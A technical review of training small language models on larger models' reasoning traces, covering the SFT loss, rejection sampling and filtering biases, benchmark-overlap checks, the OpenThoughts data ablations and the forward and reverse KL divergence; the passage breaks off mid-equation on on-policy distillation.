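# Training small language models on larger models' reasoning: method, gains, losses and generalisation

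## Teachers, students and reasoning traces

Reasoning distillation means training a small language model on worked solutions from a stronger model. A developer gives the stronger model, the teacher, a set of mathematics or programming problems and collects its answers and the working that leads to them. The developer usually discards solutions with wrong answers, then trains the smaller model, the student, to reproduce the rest. Many developers add a round of preference optimisation, which raises the probability of a chosen response relative to a rejected one.

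The main reason to train a small student is that it is cheaper to run. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, which are the values that training adjusts. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Distilling Step-by-Step!* that running a model with 175 billion parameters takes at least 350 gigabytes of memory on specialised hardware. Students mostly have between half a billion and 14 billion parameters, and the smaller ones fit on a single graphics card.

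### Tokens, sampling and the training loss

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary as the next one. To produce text, a program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. Drawing at random is sampling, and a setting called the temperature, $T$, controls how random the draw is. The model gives each candidate token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the token's probability is

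$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

As $T$ approaches zero, the top-scoring token gets all the probability and the model gives the same solution on every run. At higher temperatures, repeated runs on one problem give different solutions, some right and some wrong, so a teacher can supply many examples per problem. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, set the temperature to 0 when a model had one attempt at a problem and to 0.7 when it had 100.

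Pretraining fits these probabilities to a very large body of text and produces a base model, which continues text fluently but often does not do what a user asks. Further training on requests paired with suitable answers turns it into an instruction-tuned model. Students start from either kind. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023) tried both in *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning* and found that the base models gained more but the instruction-tuned students ended with higher scores.

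Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same next-token objective to a much smaller and more particular set of texts. Write $x$ for the problem, $y_1, \dots, y_J$ for the tokens of the teacher's response, and $p_\theta$ for the student's probabilities. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the response tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{J} \log p_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}).$$

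Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, call this the standard objective. The problem's tokens serve as context and add nothing to the loss. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.11 to the loss; at 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the total loss.

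The formula has no term for whether the final answer is right, so correctness affects training only through the choice of solutions to train on. The student predicts each token from the teacher's earlier tokens rather than its own, a practice called teacher forcing.

### Matching probabilities and copying text

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They trained a student to match all the probabilities that a teacher assigns, including those of the wrong answers. For example, a good classifier is very unlikely to label a picture of a BMW a garbage truck, but that error is still many times more probable than labelling it a carrot. Such ratios carry information about how the teacher generalises that the label "BMW" alone lacks. On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a small one made 146, but the small network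 made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities. When Hinton and colleagues left every 3 out of the student's data, the student still classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly once a single bias term was adjusted.

A language model can do the same at every token. If $q$ stands for the teacher's probabilities and $k$ runs over the vocabulary, the loss becomes

$$-\sum_{j}\sum_{k} q(k \mid x, y_{<j}) \log p_\theta(k \mid x, y_{<j}).$$

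The SFT loss is the special case in which $q$ puts all its weight on the token that appears in the text. The general form needs the teacher's probabilities at every position, which are often hard to get. Fu and colleagues, who call this approach distribution matching, used a GPT-3.5 model whose API returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. They set the probabilities of all other tokens to zero. They also had to write an algorithm to align the two token sequences, because the teacher and student split text into tokens differently. Other services return less. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) lists next-token probabilities among the things that users of proprietary models cannot see.

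The way around this came from machine translation. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, wanted the student to match the teacher's distribution over whole sentences, which means minimising

$$-\sum_{y} q(y \mid x) \log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $y$ now ranges over every possible output. Nobody can compute that sum. So they had the teacher translate the training sentences and trained the student on the translations as if they were ordinary data. Their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss in quality. For each sentence they took one high-scoring translation, which they found by beam search, a procedure that keeps several of the best partial sentences at each step. Random sampling from the teacher appears only in a footnote, as an alternative.

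Work on reasoning adopted the method in the footnote. The sum above is the student's loss averaged over the teacher's outputs, so the plain SFT loss on sampled solutions estimates it directly. Fu and colleagues call this sample matching, and in papers on reasoning students, "distillation" without further qualification usually means the same thing. Discarding wrong solutions changes the target from all the teacher's outputs to those that end correctly. Fu and colleagues also report that distribution matching usually converges faster and performs better, so sample matching is probably popular as much because it needs only text from the teacher as because of its merit.

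### Short and long chains of thought

The text in question is a chain of thought, or reasoning trace: the working that a model writes before its final answer. One problem in MATH, a dataset of competition problems that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, assembled, concerns a boy with one red, one green and one blue marble and three identical yellow ones. How many different pairs can he pick? A short chain of thought goes straight there:

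> Either both marbles are yellow, which is 1 pair, or the colours differ, which gives $\binom{4}{2} = 6$ pairs. The total is 7.

A long chain of thought on the same problem might run like this:

> There are six marbles, so $\binom{6}{2} = 15$ pairs. Wait, the yellow ones are identical, so I have counted some pairs more than once. Let me split the 15 up. Three pairs have no yellow. Nine have one yellow, but only 3 of those are distinct. Three have two yellows, and they are all the same pair, so they count as 1. That makes 3 + 3 + 1 = 7. Let me check another way. Four colours give 6 mixed pairs, and the yellow pair makes 7. Good, the answer is 7.

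Both reach 7. The long trace contains a false start, a correction and a check, and the SFT loss counts the tokens of the false start like any others. Real traces are far longer. Ren and colleagues allowed their teacher up to 16,384 tokens per response. Each response had a thinking part, set off by markers, followed by a tidy step-by-step summary with the answer. They deleted the thinking part to get a short version of every long example, on the same problem and from the same teacher.

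Training a model to write out its steps can itself improve accuracy. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems, and it solved 20.6% of the test set. When they trained it to give the answer with no steps, it solved 5.2%. On the much harder MATH problems, Hendrycks and colleagues found the same year that their models scored lower when they wrote out a solution before answering, though training on solutions did help. Those models never scored above 6.9%, and writing mostly wrong steps presumably doesn't help a model reach the right answer.

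### From borrowed explanations to long traces

In 2022, only very large models seemed able to reason step by step. Prompting them to do so raised their scores, but Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022) noted in *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* that it lowered the accuracy of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Several groups tried training small models to reason this way instead of prompting them.

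*Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (Ho, Schmid and Yun, 2022) set out a method that later work still broadly follows. The teacher writes an explanation and an answer for each question, a filter keeps the responses whose answer matches the known one, and the student trains on those by next-token prediction. The teacher was a GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, a student with 6.7 billion parameters scored 5% when prompted to reason step by step, 33% after training, and 53% when the teacher supplied up to 64 explanations per problem. On GSM8K, Cobbe's set of grade-school maths problems, the same student scored 6.75%, only slightly more than the 6.14% it scored after training on answers alone.

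Magister and colleagues did better on those problems with a larger student, an 11-billion-parameter T5 (an open Google model). Training on explanations from the 540-billion-parameter PaLM raised its accuracy from 8.11% to 21.99%. Accuracy reached 38.21% when a calculator corrected its arithmetic, so many of its remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

Fu and colleagues sampled 40 solutions to each of about 7,000 questions and kept the roughly 130,000 that were correct. Their 3-billion-parameter student's score rose from 13.5% to 22.4%, and it also improved on three other sets of word problems. But its step-by-step score on BigBench Hard, a suite of 26 varied and difficult tasks, fell from 35.8% to zero. They had expected a trade-off of this kind because they thought a small model has limited capacity, and that specialising it moves this capacity from general tasks to the target task.

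Hsieh and colleagues instead trained the student on two tasks, giving the answer and giving the explanation. The loss was $\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}$, and a prefix on the input selected the task. After training, the student could give the answer alone, so the explanations improved training without lengthening the output. Trained this way, a T5 with 770 million parameters beat PaLM on one benchmark. Li, Hessel and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, trained students as small as 125 million parameters on commonsense questions and found that sampling many explanations per question was essential.

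Gudibande and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's outputs, mostly conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the students did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without its accuracy, and raters without expertise missed the errors.

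The same work also has a more hopeful result that gets less attention: training on about 6,000 synthetic question-and-answer pairs about Wikipedia entities greatly improved performance on that narrow type of factual question. Reasoning distillation resembles this narrow case more than the broad one, since its data cover one kind of task and a program can check the answers. The warning therefore applies less to whether a student improves at mathematics than to whether it improves at other tasks.

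In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it had trained a large model by reinforcement learning, without examples of reasoning to copy. It rewarded the model for correct final answers and for keeping to a set format. The model's accuracy on a 2024 competition exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9% while its responses grew steadily longer. In one sample, the model squares an equation twice, breaks off with "Wait, wait", and starts again. The company released its models, along with smaller ones it had trained on the large model's output, so anyone with enough hardware could sample long traces.

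### What the tests measure

Most results are pass@1 scores, the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt. On small test sets, researchers often average this over several attempts. Six benchmarks appear repeatedly.

- GSM8K is the set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues collected. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic.
- MATH has 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 5,000 of them for testing, in five levels of difficulty. MATH500 is a subset of 500.
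- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, whose answers are single numbers. Hendrycks and colleagues place its problems at level 5, the hardest in MATH.
- LiveCodeBench tests programming. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, draw on dated contest problems and count a program only if it passes every hidden test. The dates let evaluators leave out problems that a model may have met in training.
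- GPQA tests graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry with 448 multiple-choice questions. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in the relevant field score 65% and skilled outsiders with web access 34%. Its Diamond subset keeps the hardest 198.
- IFEval tests obedience to instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, wrote 541 prompts with 25 types of instruction.

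Scores on GSM8K, MATH and AIME before and after training show how much a student gains from training on a teacher's mathematical reasoning. Testing the same student on LiveCodeBench, GPQA and IFEval shows how far the gain extends to other tasks and whether the student has lost any earlier abilities. Ren and colleagues argue that "does SFT generalize?" is an under-specified question, and ask under what conditions it does and with what losses.

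## How the training examples are sampled, checked and selected

In rejection sampling, developers take several solutions to each problem from the teacher and keep only those that pass an automatic check. They also have to find the problems, remove duplicates and anything that overlaps with the benchmarks, and choose and format the training examples. They often remove duplicates and overlapping problems before sampling, to avoid paying for long traces they would later discard.

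### Collecting problems

Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025), in *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, built OpenMathReasoning, an open mathematics dataset, from 620,000 discussions on the Art of Problem Solving forums. A 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family extracted 580,000 problems from the opening posts and sorted them by type. The team dropped multiple-choice questions, yes-or-no questions and problems that made no sense out of context, which left 550,000, and then dropped another 10,000 that closely resembled benchmark questions. Because a program can't check a proof by comparing answers, the model rewrote each proof question as one that has a definite answer and calls for similar techniques. The final 540,000 problems include 260,000 of these rewritten proofs. Of the rest, the model found answers in the forum threads for 190,000 and no answer for 90,000.

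Programming problems are scarcer. Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) pooled four public collections of contest problems for *OpenCodeReasoning* and had only 28,904 left after removing exact duplicates. More than a third come from one site, Codeforces.

A language model can also write the problems. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) compared 27 sources of code questions, 21 of mathematics questions and 14 of science questions, and found no clear advantage for questions written by either people or models. Students trained on the best model-written mathematics source averaged 58.8% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 58.5% for the best human-written source.

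### Sampling solutions and checking them

Both large sets use DeepSeek-R1 (R1) as a teacher. Moshkov and colleagues also used QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model from Alibaba. They sampled up to 32 solutions per problem at a temperature of 0.7, with a limit of 16,384 tokens each. Ahmad and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and ended up with 736,712 Python solutions, about 25 per problem.

Weaker teachers needed far more attempts. In *OpenMathInstruct-1*, Toshniwal, Moshkov and colleagues (2024) used Mixtral, an open model, to write solutions to the training problems of GSM8K and MATH. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution. Coverage of GSM8K reached 99.1% with 128 samples per problem, but coverage of MATH reached only 80.1% with 224. MATH coverage grew logarithmically, so each doubling of the number of samples added about the same small gain.

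In mathematics, the usual check compares the final answer with a known one. The teacher puts its answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and a program extracts it. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the same method for the accuracy reward in reinforcement learning. Deciding whether two expressions are equal is harder, and a simple program may treat 1/2, 0.5 and 2/4 as different answers. In one experiment by Guha and colleagues, the same student scored 55.0% on MATH500 with one tool for extracting and comparing answers and 82.2% with another. A checker as strict as the first would discard many correct solutions.

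Moshkov and colleagues had a language model judge whether the teacher's answer was equivalent to the known one. Where they had no known answer, they took the teacher's most common answer as correct. They did this for the 90,000 problems without an extracted answer and for all 260,000 rewritten proofs, together nearly two-thirds of the set. If the teacher makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, this method keeps the wrong solutions and discards the correct ones. The check reduced the number of solutions from 5.2 million to 3.2 million.

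A right answer can also come from wrong reasoning. In the marble problem of the previous section, adding the four colours to the three yellow marbles gives the correct answer, 7, but the sum is meaningless. The risk depends heavily on the type of question. If a teacher solves a yes-or-no question in 10% of attempts and guesses in the rest, it will be right 55% of the time. Guessing accounts for 45 of those 55 points, so more than four in five of the solutions that pass contain no valid argument. This is presumably why Moshkov and colleagues removed yes-or-no questions. When the answer is a whole number between 0 and 999, as in AIME, a blind guess almost never passes.

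To raise coverage on MATH, Toshniwal and colleagues put the reference solution in the teacher's prompt and asked for a version that used Python code. Many of the outputs just printed the answer copied from the prompt, in so many different ways that they were hard to filter out. The team therefore replaced the numbers in the solution's intermediate calculations with letters before showing it to the teacher. With these masked solutions, 224 samples per problem covered 85.9% of MATH, and the combined dataset reached 93%. The team still found rare cases of correct answers with flawed reasoning, which they did not try to remove.

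For code, the check runs the program on test inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones. This examines the whole program rather than a single number, as answer matching does, but it can miss errors that the tests don't cover. A program can pass a few small cases and still fail on an empty list or run too slowly on a large one. CodeContests, a collection of contest problems, has public tests, private tests and extra tests that its makers generated to improve coverage. Ahmad and colleagues found that R1's programs passed the public tests in 61.9% of attempts but passed all the tests in only 26.2%, so a filter with only the public tests would accept more than twice as many programs as the full suite. Thorough testing also takes a lot of computing time. CodeContests problems have 193 generated tests on average, and Ahmad and colleagues limited the number of tests to 50 when they checked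 445,000 solutions.

### How filtering favours easy problems

Even a perfect check distorts the data, because it keeps more solutions to problems that the teacher finds easy. Suppose a teacher makes 8 attempts at each problem. A problem that it solves 90% of the time yields $8 \times 0.9 = 7.2$ correct solutions on average, and one that it solves 10% of the time yields 0.8. The chance that the harder problem appears in the data at all is

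$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^8 \approx 0.57.$$

If a developer starts with 1,000 easy problems and 1,000 hard ones, the hard problems supply only a tenth of the training examples, and about 430 of them supply none. Two simple remedies are to cap the number of solutions kept per problem and to sample more solutions to the hard ones. The table gives the expected results.

| Rule | Solutions to 1,000 easy problems | Solutions to 1,000 hard problems | Hard share |
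|---|---|---|---|
| 8 samples each, keep all correct | 7,200 | 800 | 10% |
| 8 samples each, keep at most 1 | 1,000 | 570 | 36% |
| 8 samples for easy and 32 for hard, keep at most 4 | 4,000 | 2,840 | 42% |

Extra sampling can recover a problem for which the teacher has not yet produced a correct solution, which a cap alone can't do. With 32 attempts, the chance of at least one correct solution to the hard problem rises to 97%. For a problem that the teacher solves 1% of the time, the chance is only about 28%, which helps explain why coverage grows so slowly.

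OpenMathInstruct-1 has hundreds of solutions per problem on average, but most are for the easier problems. To select a smaller training set, Toshniwal and colleagues repeatedly took one solution from each problem in turn until they had enough. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on this selection scored 37.0% on 1,000 held-out MATH problems, against 35.0% for a student trained on a random sample. On GSM8K, where the imbalance is milder, the scores were 75.3% and 74.3%. Both gains are in the expected direction, but gains this small on 1,000 problems could be partly due to chance.

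Moshkov and colleagues estimated each problem's difficulty from 32 attempts by an older mathematics model, then sampled more solutions for the harder problems that had a known answer. The restriction to known answers makes sense because a majority vote would often pick a wrong answer on problems the teacher usually gets wrong.

The strongest sign that this bias matters comes from code. Ahmad and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter student on 445,618 solutions to CodeContests problems without filtering them for correctness, and it scored 54.1% on LiveCodeBench. Training on only the 151,251 solutions that passed the tests lowered the score to 47.0%. The smaller dataset doesn't fully explain the drop, because training on an equal number of solutions that failed the tests gave 52.3%. The failed solutions belonged to harder problems, and a student can evidently learn something from a wrong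 solution. On CodeContests itself, students trained on the two filtered sets scored almost the same, at 15.3% for correct solutions and 15.5% for incorrect ones. Since the two sets cover different problems, the experiment can't separate the effect of correctness from that of difficulty. Ahmad and colleagues released the dataset without a correctness filter.

### Test-set overlap and format

If a test question appears in the training data, the student's score on it says little about its ability. Contest problems circulate widely, so exact matching isn't enough. Guha and colleagues discard a training question if it fails either of two tests. The first computes a similarity between two texts $a$ and $b$,

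$$s = 100 \times \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(a, b)}{\max(|a|, |b|)},$$

where LCS is the length of the longest sequence of characters that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. A score of 75 counts as overlap. If two questions of 200 and 190 characters share a sequence of 160, the score is 80 and the training question goes. The second test looks for any run of 13 tokens that appears in both texts.

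Each test catches some copies that the other misses. A 200-character test question inside a 1,000-character prompt scores only about 20 on the first test, but the second finds the shared run. Replacing one word in every few with a synonym breaks up the shared runs but leaves most of the characters unchanged, so the first test can still catch the copy. Guha and colleagues tried the combination on 3,092 copied or altered test questions and 3,000 clean ones. It missed 12 of the copied or altered questions and wrongly discarded 1.4% of the clean ones. A thoroughly rewritten or translated question would probably still go undetected.

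Ahmad and colleagues instead compared questions by meaning. They represented each question as a vector, found its nearest neighbour in the benchmarks, and had two language models judge the closest pairs. They then read the 90 suspicious cases themselves and decided that none was a real match, so they removed nothing.

Some papers check or fix the format of the responses. Ahmad and colleagues required each response to have a marked thinking part followed by a block of code that a parser could read. Moshkov and colleagues found that R1's responses sometimes ended in a summary that contained only the answer. They had another model write up to four new summaries for each solution, rejected any whose answer had changed, and kept the longest, so the student learns from R1's reasoning and the other model's summaries.

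### The OpenThoughts comparisons

Most datasets combine many choices, so it is hard to tell which of them helped. OpenThoughts is the main attempt to test them one at a time. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2026) ran more than 1,000 experiments for it and published the results at the ICLR conference as *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*. For each option, they built a set of 31,600 examples, trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student on it, and averaged the student's scores over eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science. They usually kept the best option before moving on to the next step. R1 was the teacher until the last step, which compared teachers.

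| Choice | Options | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of code sources | 1 / 2 / 4 / 8 / 16 | 39.9 / 41.3 / 38.6 / 37.0 / 36.4 |
| Number of mathematics sources | 1 / 2 / 4 / 8 / 16 | 37.6 / 34.3 / 34.7 / 35.8 / 33.8 |
| Answers per code question (duplicate questions kept) | 1 / 4 / 16 | 39.8 / 41.2 / 41.3 |
| Answers per mathematics question (exact duplicates removed) | 1 / 4 / 16 | 41.7 / 39.2 / 40.1 |
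| Filter for code answers | random / GPT-4o-mini check | 39.8 / 40.7 |
| Filter for mathematics answers | random / GPT-4o-mini check | 41.6 / 40.0 |
| Filter for science answers | random / GPT-4o-mini check | 36.5 / 35.6 |
| Teacher for code | R1 / QwQ-32B | 42.3 / 44.2 |
| Teacher for mathematics | R1 / QwQ-32B | 41.6 / 44.2 |

The standard errors are mostly around half a point, but they come from testing the same trained model repeatedly, so they leave out the variation between training runs. That variation may be large, since the score for R1 as the code teacher is 38.0 in the full results but 42.3 in the main comparison. Differences of a point or two are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

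The choice of questions had large effects. The best and worst sources of code questions differed by 17.2 points with the same teacher and the same number of examples. Adding sources generally lowered the score, and Guha and colleagues conclude that quality matters more than diversity. But they always added sources in order of rank, so a mixture of 16 includes some poor ones. The experiment shows that weak sources do harm, but not whether variety among equally good sources would help.

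Selecting questions within a source also worked well. For mathematics, keeping the questions to which GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave the longest answers raised the average from 35.2 with random selection to 41.9. For code, keeping the questions that GPT-4o-mini, another small OpenAI model, rated hardest raised the average from 39.7 to 43.0. That gain came entirely from the mathematics and science benchmarks, while the score on the code benchmarks fell from 28.6 to 27.7.

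Sampling several answers per question made little difference when the total number of examples stayed fixed. In the full results for mathematics, one answer per question did best, although the main text gives four as the best number. Guha and colleagues still chose 16 because good questions are limited, and sampling 16 answers turns each question into 16 examples.

They also conclude that filtering answers is not worthwhile, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Their unfiltered baseline had 63,200 examples, twice as many as the filtered sets, so the fair comparison is with a random half. Several filters beat that half in code, where the best, a simple text classifier, scored 42.3 against 39.8. No filter beat random selection in mathematics. However, the correctness check relied on GPT-4o-mini, which is much weaker than R1 at competition mathematics, to judge each solution without a known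 answer to compare it with. The result is therefore better evidence that GPT-4o-mini is a poor judge than that wrong solutions are harmless.

Two further experiments test more directly whether checking solutions helps. An earlier release, OpenThoughts-114K, contained only solutions that had passed a check, except in science. Guha and colleagues compared it with an unchecked version. The 7-billion-parameter student scored higher when trained on the unchecked version (45.0 against 41.9), but the 32-billion-parameter student scored higher with the checked one (64.5 against 62.1). The reason for this difference is unclear. In the other experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote unit tests for Python solutions. A student trained on 16,000 examples that passed this check scored 36.0% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 38.5% for one trained on 16,000 unfiltered examples.

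A teacher's own test scores are a poor guide to how well its students will do. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1 in every subject, though R1 scores 8 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 23 points higher on JEEBench, a set of questions from Indian engineering entrance exams. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, was a far worse teacher than either, and its students averaged 29.0 in code and 30.6 in mathematics.

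The final dataset, OpenThoughts3-1.2M, has 850,000 examples in mathematics, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science. QwQ-32B generated all the answers, and they were not filtered. The dataset contains only about 75,000 different questions.

### A thousand examples or a million

Some developers train on far fewer examples. In 2025, the s1 and LIMO teams each picked about 1,000 difficult, high-quality problems, largely by hand, and trained on those alone. The argument is that the model has already learned most of the mathematics in pretraining, so fine-tuning only has to show it how to write a long trace. *Skill-Aware Data Selection and Fine-Tuning for Data-Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (2026) cites both as evidence that a carefully selected set often works better than a much larger random sample.

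Training on a small set may also preserve more of a model's ability to follow instructions. Moshkov and colleagues wanted solutions that mix reasoning with Python code, but neither R1 nor QwQ-32B produced them when prompted, probably because so much training on reasoning had weakened this ability. They instead used a 32-billion-parameter model trained on LIMO's small set of examples, which included code in about half of its solutions.

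With so few examples, results depend heavily on which model generated the traces. Guha and colleagues report that training on the s1 problems with R1's traces gave 95.4% on MATH500 and 63.6% on GPQA Diamond, while traces from Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, gave 87.0% and 51.5%.

The evidence for large training sets is strongest in code. Ahmad and colleagues accept that a tiny dataset can bring out long reasoning, but note that work on such sets concentrates on mathematics and seldom tests code. Their own student kept improving as they increased the training set from 25,000 to 736,712 examples, with no plateau, and the biggest gain came from adding new and varied problems. They also tested students that other groups had trained on R1's solutions. On LiveCodeBench, a 7-billion-parameter student trained on Bespoke-Stratos (16,700 examples, according to the survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning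 LLMs*, 2026) scored 14.7%, one trained on OpenThoughts-114K scored 25.5%, and their own, trained on OpenCodeReasoning, scored 51.3%. Part of the difference comes from subject matter, because the first two sets are not all code. Only 20,000 of the 114,000 examples in OpenThoughts-114K are.

In mathematics, the effects of dataset size and quality are harder to separate. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on successive OpenThoughts datasets scored 12.7% on the 2025 AIME with 17,000 examples, 25.3% with 114,000 and 38.7% with a million. The next dataset, with 1.2 million examples, raised the score by another 14.6 points. A 20% increase in data can't plausibly explain that gain, and the main changes were better questions and a different teacher. Guha and colleagues also report that students trained on their data did better than those trained on LIMO or on s1 with R1's traces, and that scores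 on most benchmarks were still rising at a million examples.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Advocates of small sets claim that 1,000 good examples can beat a large random sample, and no one who favours large sets is defending random samples. LIMO's published model also has 32 billion parameters, and a larger model has probably learned more mathematics before fine-tuning. For student models of around 7 billion parameters, the evidence favours using as many good examples as the budget allows.

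Newer work is mostly about better ways to choose from the large pools of examples that now exist. *Skill-Aware Data Selection* organises problems by the skills needed to solve them, and *Tailoring the Curriculum* (2026) scores a dataset on its quality, its relative difficulty and the particular student's ability.

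## What fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions optimises

Whichever examples a developer selects, the student trains on them with the SFT loss, and a short calculation shows what it must do to lower that loss. As before, $q(y \mid x)$ and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ are the probabilities that teacher and student give to a complete response $y$. The expected loss on solutions sampled from the teacher is the sum that Kim and Rush set out to minimise, and it splits into two parts:

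$$-\sum_y q(y \mid x)\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \underbrace{\sum_y q(y \mid x)\log\frac{q(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)} + \underbrace{\Big(-\sum_y q(y \mid x)\log q(y \mid x)\Big)}_{H(q)}.$$

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between teacher and student, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The second is the entropy of the teacher's distribution, which measures how varied its solutions are. Training the student can't change the entropy, so minimising the SFT loss means minimising KL(teacher ‖ student). In practice, a developer estimates the sum from a handful of solutions per problem, and a student trained repeatedly on those solutions can also lower its training loss by memorising them.

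Rejection sampling changes the target. If $Z(x)$ is the teacher's pass rate on the problem, the solutions that survive the check come from

$$q^{+}(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} q(y \mid x)/Z(x) & \text{if } y \text{ passes,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The same calculation holds with $q^{+}$ in place of $q$, so the student now moves towards the teacher's distribution given a correct answer. The two targets differ by $\mathrm{KL}(q^{+}\|\,q) = \log(1/Z(x))$, which is 0.11 for a problem that the teacher solves 90% of the time and 2.3 for one it solves 10% of the time. A student that matched $q^{+}$ exactly would pass the check on every training problem, including those its teacher usually fails, so in principle a student can be more accurate than its teacher.

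### Covering everything the teacher does

The KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. The version above, the forward divergence, weights each response by how often the teacher writes it. If the teacher sometimes writes a solution that the student gives almost no probability, the logarithm becomes very large. To lower the loss, the student must therefore give some probability to everything the teacher writes, including solutions that use methods the student can't carry out.

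Suppose a teacher solves counting problems by listing cases 60% of the time and with generating functions, an algebraic technique, the other 40%. Let $q_i$ be the teacher's share for method $i$, $w_i$ the student's share, and $d_i$ the divergence that remains between their solutions when both use that method. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta) = \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{w_i} + \sum_i q_i d_i.$$

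The choice that best fits the fine-tuning objective is $w_i = q_i$, however large $d_i$ is. This can lower the student's accuracy. If the student gets 80% of problems right by listing cases but only 10% with generating functions, copying a teacher that uses the two methods 60% and 40% of the time gives it a score of 52%. It would score 80% if it always listed cases.

The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,q)$, weights responses by how often the student writes them. It equals $\sum_i w_i\,(\log(w_i/q_i) + c_i)$, where $c_i$ is the remaining divergence in that direction. The shares $w_i$ that minimise this sum are proportional to $q_i e^{-c_i}$. If $c_i$ is 1 for listing cases and 5 for generating functions, the student lists cases in 98.8% of its attempts and scores 79%.

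*MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) argues more generally that a small language model trained to cover a large teacher's whole distribution ends up giving high probability to text the teacher would almost never write. The counting example exaggerates this problem because it treats the student's skill at each method as fixed, when practice with generating functions should make the student better at using them. With enough capacity and perfect optimisation, the two divergences have the same minimum, but *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that these conditions rarely hold for language models.

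Covering also has a benefit, since it keeps the student's output varied. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) found that summaries became less diverse as they moved step by step from the forward to the reverse divergence. No single divergence was best across all their tasks.

### Learning from one text and continuing another

The forward divergence also splits up by token:

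$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

The average is over text that the teacher wrote, but in use the student has to continue its own text. Researchers call the teacher's text off-policy data and text that the student has just sampled on-policy data. The mismatch between training and use is known as exposure bias. Agarwal and colleagues describe how an early error can put the student in a context unlike anything in its training data, where further errors are more likely.

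A simple calculation shows why length might matter. If each token carries a 0.01% chance of an error the student can't recover from, the chance of finishing $n$ tokens without one is $0.9999^n$, which is about 95% for 500 tokens but only 37% for 10,000. Under this assumption, long traces should be very bad training data for a small model.

Real models do much better than that. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen3-8B scores 76.0% on the 2024 AIME when it writes a long trace and 29.1% when it skips the thinking part. The simple model is too pessimistic because it treats every slip as final. Long traces contain checks and corrections, like the one that caught the double-counted marbles, and a student that learns to check its work can undo many of its slips. If it corrects 95% of them, the rate of fatal slips drops to 0.0005% per token, and 95% of 10,000-token solutions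 contain no fatal slip. However, the student has only seen the teacher recover from the teacher's own slips, and it may make kinds of slips that the teacher never makes.

### On-policy distillation

The main reply to both problems is to let the student write the training text. In on-policy distillation, the student attempts a problem and the teacher computes the probability that it would have given to each token of the attempt. Training then minimises

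$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big] = \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,q),$$

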